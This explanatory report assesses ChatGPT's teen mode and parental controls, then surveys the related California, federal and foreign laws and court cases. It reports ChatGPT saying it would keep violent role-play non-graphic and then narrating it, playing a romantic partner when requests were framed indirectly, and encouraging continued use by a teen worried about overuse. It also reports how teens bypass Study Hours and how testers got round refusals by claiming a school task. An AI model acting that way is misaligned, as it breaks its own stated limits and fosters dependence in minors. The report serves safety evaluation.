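ChatGPT's clearest success was in refusing sexual role-play. The institute found that every time testers requested romantic or sexual role-play, ChatGPT refused, explained the limit and changed the subject. It did so both before and after the launch of the new teen mode, so the mode doesn't explain the refusals. This is still the most reassuring result in the assessment for parents worried about the kind of relationship that Megan Garcia described in her lawsuit against Character.AI.

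But the refusals depended on how a request was worded. ChatGPT rejected openly romantic messages but played along as a partner when a tester wrote as though they were already a couple, by asking a jealous question or offering to buy it clothes. Its limits on violent role-play were weaker. Twice, it said it would not take part or would keep the scene non-graphic, then narrated it in the first person. OpenAI's rules for the model forbid first-person violent role-play with under-18s even when it isn't graphic.

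Testers checked for emotional dependence by sending 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies after the launch were much like those before it, and some were almost identical. ChatGPT named a favourite colour, described its fears, and agreed to talk all night while mentioning that sleep was important. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it sympathised and then told her she didn't have to stop.

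Replies such as naming a favourite colour are minor, and a chatbot that refused to name one might just seem rude. More worryingly, ChatGPT rarely suggested a trusted adult when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT itself, though it reliably did so when a tester described a problem with a stranger online or an aggressive brother. A test lasting a few weeks with adult testers cannot measure whether such replies make a teenager dependent.

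### Study Hours, Quiet Hours and break reminders

Teenagers could easily get around Study Hours, a schedule that a parent can set. A small edit, made once per conversation, let them send a message outside Study Mode, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment that the institute's testers gave it. Even without the edit, 43% of ChatGPT's replies to a 13-year-old's account during Study Hours offered a button that showed the answer.

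Outside Study Hours, ChatGPT completed the homework assignment in all 80 tests after the launch, compared with about 80% before it. In 91% of the tests after the launch, it first showed a reminder about Study Mode. The reminder seems to have replaced some refusals, making it slightly easier for teenagers to get ChatGPT to do their homework.

Quiet Hours worked better. During the hours a parent had blocked, the app shut down completely, and testers could get around the block only by changing a setting on the device. OpenAI could close that gap by enforcing the parent's schedule from its own servers, as the institute recommends. Until then, Quiet Hours will probably stop teenagers who aren't trying to get around it, but not those who have heard about the setting. It also doesn't prevent teenagers from using another company's chatbot.

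Testers saw only two break reminders across nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. OpenAI has said the reminder responds to 90 minutes of activity within three hours, but these results suggest that it depends on the length of one chat. A teenager who starts a new chat for each subject might never see it.

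If reminders come mostly in very long chats, OpenAI's figure on how often teenagers stop after seeing one also leaves out many heavy users.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI rejected the findings the day the institute published them, and its main objection was about the alerts. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) included a statement that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. An OpenAI representative told Tech Times UK that linking accounts can take several hours because the company checks that it isn't connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. Once accounts are linked, OpenAI aims to send an alert in less than an hour.

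Before publication, the institute sent a draft to OpenAI to check, and OpenAI replied that accounts must have been linked for about three hours before they can receive alerts. The institute rechecked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and stood by its conclusion. Writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) adds that some failures occurred well after that delay.

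The strength of the finding depends on how many accounts had been linked long enough, which the institute hasn't specified. If each conversation has a chance p of triggering an alert, the chance that n conversations trigger none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 13 valid conversations, a system that caught more than about 21% of crises would have a 5% chance or less of sending no alerts. With only five, it would have to catch more than about 45% for that result to be as unlikely.

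Unless hardly any of the accounts were valid, the tests rule out the possibility that alerts work nearly every time on newly linked accounts, but they don't show that alerts never work. OpenAI could settle how reliable the alerts are by publishing how many flagged conversations on linked accounts led to an alert, and how quickly.

The delay is a weakness even if it explains every missing alert. The institute had linked its accounts before it started any conversation, and nothing showed the parent that the alerts were still inactive. OpenAI added the waiting time to its help page only after reviewing the draft. Some parents will link accounts on the evening they become worried, and those families need the alerts most in the first three hours.

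*ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's other objections. OpenAI said its larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s during the test period. The article gives no figures, and OpenAI's claim and the institute's can both be true. The total would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT when school restarted, if OpenAI identified more of its users as minors, or if ChatGPT mentioned hotlines more often in conversations about drugs, as it did in the institute's tests. A rising total doesn't show the share of real crises in which a teenager saw a hotline, which is the figure that matters. On crisis referrals, the institute's figures are the better evidence, and the linking delay doesn't affect them.

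OpenAI confirmed that it intentionally lets teenagers leave Study Mode during Study Hours, and said that it had consulted teenagers and education experts. This is a reasonable design for a 17-year-old, and the help page is clear that Study Hours don't block access. The disagreement is about the name, since a parent who sets "Study Hours" may assume that a teenager can't easily switch them off.

OpenAI also said that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, and that some weaker protections apply in the meantime. That would explain why the institute's seven-day test with accounts registered as 19-year-olds never triggered it. It also means that a 13-year-old who gives a false age can spend up to two weeks without the full teen mode.

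ABC News notes that OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media, which could make it more lenient, while the organisation's campaigning could make it harsher. Neither influence would easily distort a count of replies that named a hotline, and OpenAI has had the chance to publish its own count.

### Mental health apps and other chatbots

In the institute's tests of AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures of the same kind led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A call is harder to miss than an email, and OpenAI's target is an hour. The institute accepts that ChatGPT may need a different system because it is a much larger, global product.

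A company of OpenAI's size could staff a telephone line to alert parents, at least in its main languages, if few teenagers' accounts were linked to a parent's. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 had a conversation each week that needed a human reviewer, there would be 100,000 reviews a week, or about ten every minute. But OpenAI can alert only linked parents, so if 1% of the teenagers were linked, reviewers would face about 1,000 cases a week, or six an hour. Avoiding false alarms would be harder, since a mistaken phone call at midnight is more frightening than a mistaken email.

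Other general chatbots have also done badly, though the results can't be compared directly with those for ChatGPT for Teens. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Common Sense Media, 2025), produced with a mental health laboratory at Stanford University, rated the use of ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI for mental health support as an unacceptable risk to teenagers. The four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they consistently failed to recognise other mental health problems that affect about one young person in five. In January 2026 Common Sense Media also judged Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, unsafe for teenagers.

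That weakness fits the later results for ChatGPT, whose replies about suicide were much more likely to name a hotline than its replies about depression or eating disorders. A message that mentions suicide is easy to classify, but a teenager who has stopped sleeping and thinks strangers are sending her messages may never use a word that software flags as a sign of danger.

Older tests are less informative about what a teenager would encounter today. In its August 2025 report *Fake friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT replies (53%) about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse to be harmful. Its researchers sent those prompts through the interface for software developers, so the test didn't involve teen accounts or parental controls. When ChatGPT refused a request, they could often get the information by claiming that it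 was for somebody else or for a school task, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

ChatGPT has since improved on the most dangerous requests. In the institute's tests a year later, it generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. *Fake friend* also found that 47% of the harmful replies included a suggestion for continuing the conversation. Such criticism may be one reason ChatGPT now asks teenagers so few questions. If so, OpenAI removed useful safety checks along with prompts to keep chatting, though replies in teen mode still often closed with an offer of more help.

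No published test seems to have checked whether parental alerts work on Gemini or Meta AI, or whether teenagers can bypass either product's time limits. This gap is serious for Gemini because a Google product is the main AI for about a quarter of young users.

OpenAI also runs its own tests. It has committed to including evaluations for under-18s in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and the institute gave it credit for that. These evaluations can show how often a model gives a harmful reply to a teenager, using far more prompts than outsiders could send by hand, but they can't show whether an alert reaches a parent. When the institute published its assessment, OpenAI had released no safety data on individual features such as alerts.

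## Who has to act: laws, company rules and the burden on parents

A parent who receives no alert can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the software failed. OpenAI can check, and only OpenAI can repair the software. Terms of use, laws and court rulings determine whether a company has to do either, and who is responsible for the harm if it doesn't.

### Terms of use and the Raine case

OpenAI's terms of use ban under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and ban anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI relied on both rules in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of an NBC News article. In the filing, quoted by Futurism, the company argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or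 improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. It also told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI publicly defended the filing, saying it gave the court the full picture, including difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of looking for fault in everyone else (PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*).

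The consent rule could not have protected Adam. While he was alive, ChatGPT had no parental controls through which his parents could give or refuse consent, and OpenAI took users' word on their age. The rule's only practical use came after his death, when OpenAI used it as a defence in court. The rule against self-harm is stranger, because it treats a symptom of a user's crisis as a breach of the terms.

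American product law usually excuses a manufacturer for misuse only if the misuse was not reasonably foreseeable. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to respond to messages from suicidal teenagers, so it is hard to call such messages unforeseeable. But California juries can divide blame by percentage, so they could hold OpenAI only partly responsible.

The Raines regarded parental controls as something OpenAI had a duty to provide to families. Their lawsuit asked for mandatory age verification, parental consent and parental controls, and for ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

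According to *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026), Anthropic requires every user to register and disables accounts that seem, from their activity, to belong to under-18s. Google protects registered under-18s on Gemini, but anyone can start a conversation without an account.

### California's four laws

California probably has the most detailed American rules on teenagers and chatbots. Most of the dates and penalties below come from the law firm Orrick's tracker of state laws, last updated on 10 November 2026.

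| Law | Main duty | Starts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots need a suicide and self-harm protocol, plus extra safeguards for known minors | 1 January 2026, but the safeguards for known minors end on 1 January 2027 | Anyone injured by a violation |
| AB 1043 | Phones and computers pass a user's age range to apps, which must ask for it | 1 January 2027, and 1 July 2027 for existing devices and apps | Attorney general, up to $7,500 per child |
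| AB 2246 | Online services likely to attract children must protect their privacy and take reasonable steps to prevent harm | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general and other public prosecutors |
| SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Companion chatbots that admit children need default protections and parental controls | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Public prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child, and children who suffer actual harm |

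SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that only handle customer service or productivity tasks. ChatGPT probably counts, because people also use it for companionship. For minors, the law requires a disclosure that the chatbot is AI, periodic reminders to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). These duties apply only when the company knows that the user is a minor, so a company that never checks users' ages has fewer duties to teenagers.

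AB 1043 makes it harder for developers to claim they don't know a user's age. Whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, and the law treats a developer that receives the age range as knowing it. But the age is self-reported, so it can be false. Companies that make an effort to comply are not liable for mistakes, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*.

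Developers must trust the age signal unless they have "clear and convincing" information that the age is wrong. A court may have to decide whether a user typing "I am 13" meets that standard.

AB 1043 also doesn't specify what a developer must do for a child once it has the signal, as Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out. The other laws set those requirements.

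AB 2246, California's 2026 law on default privacy settings, replaces the state's 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code and leaves out provisions that federal courts had found unconstitutional. The April version of the bill required services to give children high privacy settings by default, according to the California Legislature (2026). The signed law also lets a child void contract terms tied to a design feature, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). Terms of use are a contract, so this may make it harder for a company to enforce them against a teenager.

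Adam's Law, which lawmakers named after Adam Raine, protects children even if their families do nothing. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to switch off notifications and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day on their chatbots. They must also switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some leeway from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

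Teenagers on ChatGPT today have reason to refuse to link accounts with a parent, because a linked parent can add restrictions. Under Adam's Law, a parent can also remove restrictions, so a teenager who wants more than two hours has reason to ask for a link. This might increase linking more than reminders do, although some parents would link only to lift the limits.

For a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the company must alert a linked parent, give the child a direct route to a crisis line, or both. If it alerts the parent, it must tell the child, and it must not send an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm. That exception would cover the girl whose violent stepfather is her linked parent, if the company knew about the violence. A company could meet this duty with the crisis line alone, so the law doesn't guarantee an alert even to linked parents.

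Once the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it has a separate duty to notify a parent if practicable, whether or not the parent's account is linked to the child's. It must also keep the records for at least three years, which would help a family prove what happened. The duty to notify has no exception for a dangerous parent.

Adam's Law also requires large companies to have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, with a summary for the attorney general and a shorter one for the public. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, an exemption that covers most makers of companion apps.

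Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors on 1 January 2027, but its own safeguards don't begin until 1 July. For those six months, California will have a general suicide protocol but no specific rules on break reminders or sexual material for children using chatbots. Companies are unlikely to remove features they must soon restore, but teenagers will depend on companies choosing to keep them.

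### Federal bills and rules abroad

The strictest federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. In late June it was still waiting for a vote by the full Senate, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies.

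The rival CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off notifications. Much of its protection would depend on parents using these settings, whereas the GUARD Act wouldn't let a parent allow a companion chatbot.

Australia's age limit on social media doesn't cover chatbots, but industry codes that eSafety registered in September 2025 took effect for AI companions in March 2026. They require companies to keep minors away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm, using age checks where the risk warrants it. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

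Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in part. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Act applies when a chatbot searches the web, lets users share its output with one another, or produces pornography. A private conversation with a simple companion app could therefore fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Neither rule requires a teen mode or a parental alert. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless a parent consents.

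### How courts have assigned blame

The clearest ruling so far on a company's responsibility for harm to teenagers that has several causes came in New Mexico's case against Meta. The state sued in December 2023, alleging that Meta's design choices and deceptive statements exposed children to harm. On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found Facebook and Instagram a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). Including the amount from the earlier phase of the trial, the total is $942 million (New Mexico Legislature, 2026, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*).

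Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. He accepted that New Mexico's teenagers may face more threats to their mental health than teenagers elsewhere, but held that Meta must still repair the harm it causes (IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital Superfund site*). If other courts apply this reasoning to chatbots, evidence that a teenager was already depressed or had troubles at home would not by itself free the company from responsibility.

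The judge also ordered warnings, restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for under-18s. According to Education Week (2026), the measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal. A public nuisance case also concerns harm to a whole community, whereas the Raines have to prove what caused one death.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before a final ruling, so the speech question remains open.

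Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October repeated many of the allegations that Meta had settled in August. In November, Oregon sued OpenAI for $2 billion, alleging that inadequate age verification and parental controls contributed to the Tumbler Ridge shooting (EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026)). None of these allegations against OpenAI has been proved.

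### Who carries each duty

The table applies four questions to the main protections. The last column reflects the laws and cases above, and much of it is unsettled.

| Protection | Who must act first | Who can see that it failed | Who can repair it | Who answers for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared age limit | Teenager, by telling the truth | Company, if it checks | Company | Disputed, though OpenAI's terms point to the user |
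| Age prediction | Company | Company, and outside testers in part | Company | Largely untested |
| Age signal from a phone | Whoever sets up the phone | Often nobody | Whoever controls the phone | In California from 2027, a company that ignores the signal |
| Default protections in a teen mode | Company | Company and outside testers | Company | In California from July 2027, the company |
| Time limits and feature settings | Parent and teenager, by linking | Parent, in part | Parent for the settings, company for loopholes | In practice, mostly the family |
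| Parental alerts | Parent and teenager, by linking | Company | Company | Disputed |
| Ban on minors | Company | Company for missed minors, nobody for those who go elsewhere | Company, on its own service | Company, for minors it should have caught |

Among parental controls, alerts divide the work between families and companies most poorly. The family has to act first, but only the company can tell when an alert should have been sent and wasn't, and fix the cause. Time limits suit parents much better because parents can see when a limit isn't working. A parent who sets Quiet Hours for 10pm can notice a teenager typing at midnight.

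### Does relying on parental controls shift responsibility?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Parents lack the information to spot danger in a chatbot conversation.
2. The company controls the design that makes a conversation safe or dangerous.
3. Few parents use the controls.
4. When a control fails to protect a child, people count the failure as the parents'.

If all four hold, a company that relies on parental controls shifts the job of protecting teenagers to the people least able to do it, and avoids blame when they can't.

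The first premise is strong for conversations, since many parents don't know that their teenager uses a chatbot at all. ChatGPT's controls also don't let parents read chats (TechRepublic, *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, 2026), and there are good reasons for that. But parents know things about their child that no company does, such as whether the child has stopped eating dinner or seeing friends.

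The second premise is nearly beyond dispute. Parents can't retrain a model, and they can adjust only the settings a company provides. But they control their teenager's phone and can keep it out of the bedroom at night whatever OpenAI does.

The third is well supported for social media but unproven for chatbots, because OpenAI hasn't published its figures on account linking. The company might also be causing low use by making its controls hard to find. In that case, the remedy might be better controls, and Adam's Law requires companies to promote them and test whether families can find and use them.

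The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. In the Raine case, OpenAI blamed Adam's use of ChatGPT, and the reports of its filing don't show that it blamed his parents for failing to supervise him. The consent rule could still support such an argument, because a company can say that a parent who consented to a teenager's use of ChatGPT accepted the risk.

Under SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, a parent's consent is no defence to a claim that a service harmed a child's mental health. Adam's Law has no such clause, although its duties add to any that other laws impose. A company might therefore argue that a parent who linked an account and lifted the two-hour limit chose the risk. Legislators could prevent that by copying the clause from SB 976.

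Deciding who should carry each duty also requires a principle. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident costs should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The company is plainly in that position for crisis referrals, sexual role-play and missed alerts, while the parent usually is for bedtimes and for noticing that a child has changed.

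The argument that parental controls shift the burden onto parents therefore holds against companies that offer the controls instead of safe defaults, but not against the controls themselves. The simplest test is what protects a teenager whose parents do nothing. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, ChatGPT's extra content protections applied only to teenagers whose accounts were linked to a parent's, so the others had just the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI has since begun applying those protections by default to accounts it classifies as belonging to under-18s. Parental controls that add to these defaults shift much less of the burden.

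### The case for leaving more to parents

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for ITIF, argues that solutions should start with parents. Families approach technology differently and children have different needs, so a uniform ban or time limit will be wrong for many of them. Until a parent steps in, the two-hour default in Adam's Law treats a 17-year-old who practises Spanish with a chatbot for three hours the same as a 13-year-old who spends three hours with a romantic character.

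Age checks for everyone also burden people who were never at risk. Ambrose proposes an optional "child flag" instead. A parent would set it once on a device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. This would collect less data than California's system, which asks for an age on every device. But like parental controls, the flag would not protect teenagers whose parents never set it up.

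Ambrose accepts that children's suicides show a need for rules, and the report's recommendations include addressing conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts. Ambrose's disagreement with Adam's Law is therefore mostly about time limits, content rules and universal age checks, and much less about crises.

Parents' rights are a stronger objection to bans than to defaults. Under the GUARD Act, a parent who believed a companion chatbot was helping a lonely child could not let the child use it. A default that parents can change respects their judgement and still protects children whose parents have made no decision. Some parents will judge badly, but parents already make riskier decisions for their children, such as when to let them drive.

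Free-speech law also limits what American governments can require. Courts have blocked parts of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code and of SB 976, and civil liberties groups consider the GUARD Act's wording too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

A Supreme Court case from 2000 shows how parental controls can count against stricter rules. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*, the court struck down a law that led many cable companies to show sexual channels only at night. Households could already ask their cable company to block a channel, which the court saw as a less restrictive way to protect children. Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had done so. The government argued that this proved blocking didn't work, but the court replied that few parents might have known about it or wanted it.

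A chatbot company could use that reasoning today to challenge a mandatory restriction, by pointing to its parental controls and blaming low uptake on parents' preferences. In 2025, however, the court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, so governments have more freedom to restrict access to sexual material. Ordinary conversation about sadness or friendship would have stronger protection if courts decide that a chatbot's replies are speech.

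### What medicine bottles suggest

Injury researchers distinguish passive protections, such as airbags, which work without any effort from the person at risk or their carers, from active ones, such as seat belts, which need effort every time. Keeping medicines on a high shelf is active, and one lapse can poison a toddler. A child-resistant cap is nearly passive, since an adult only has to close the bottle.

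From 1974, American rules required child-resistant caps on most oral prescription drugs. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), the economist Gregory Rodgers analyzed deaths of children under five up to 1992. After allowing for changes in drug supply and general improvements in child safety, he estimated that the packaging had cut the death rate by up to 45%, or about 24 deaths a year.

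Kip Viscusi, another economist, had taken a much less favourable view of safety caps in *The Lulling Effect* (1984). He found no clear fall in aspirin poisonings beyond the existing trend after aspirin bottles began carrying the caps in 1972, and poisonings from some unprotected painkillers rose. He argued that the caps lulled parents into taking less care with all medicines, and that some parents left the caps off because they were awkward. In 2002, Rodgers estimated that the packaging had cut children's deaths from aspirin by about a third.

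The two findings are compatible, because parents can relax without cancelling the whole benefit. Suppose a protection prevents a share b of the harm, and parents' reduced care raises the number of dangerous situations by a share k. The risk that remains, compared with no protection, is:

remaining risk = (1 − b) × (1 + k)

If a protection prevents a share b of the harm, it does more harm than good only when it increases the number of dangerous situations by a proportion k larger than b ÷ (1 − b). If it prevents half of the harm, the number of dangerous situations would have to double before the benefit disappeared. If it prevents 5%, a rise of just over 5% is enough to cancel the benefit. Viscusi's objection is therefore most serious for weak protections that parents trust, such as an alert that seldom arrives, because false reassurance could easily outweigh the small benefit.

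The risk that parents become less watchful matters less for protections they don't notice. Parents who never knew a chatbot might agree to romantic role-play won't relax because it refuses. Companies could reduce the risk further by telling parents plainly what the alerts miss.

A parent who tires of requests for more time may switch off the limits altogether, just as some people left the caps off the bottles Viscusi studied. Adam's Law lets parents change each default separately, so lifting the time limit doesn't also switch on notifications or memory.

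Default settings will probably protect teenagers less well than child-resistant caps protect toddlers because, unlike a toddler with a pill bottle, a teenager can look up how to get around a chatbot's settings or switch to another company's chatbot.

Packaging law also sets a pass mark, which chatbot laws lack. In the American test, at least 85% of young children must fail to open the package within five minutes, and 80% must still fail after a demonstration. At least 90% of older adults must be able to open it. The rule thus limits both how many children get in and how many adults are shut out. Adam's Law requires companies to document how they tested their protections, but it doesn't set the share of crises in which a chatbot must offer help or the share of harmless questions it must answer.
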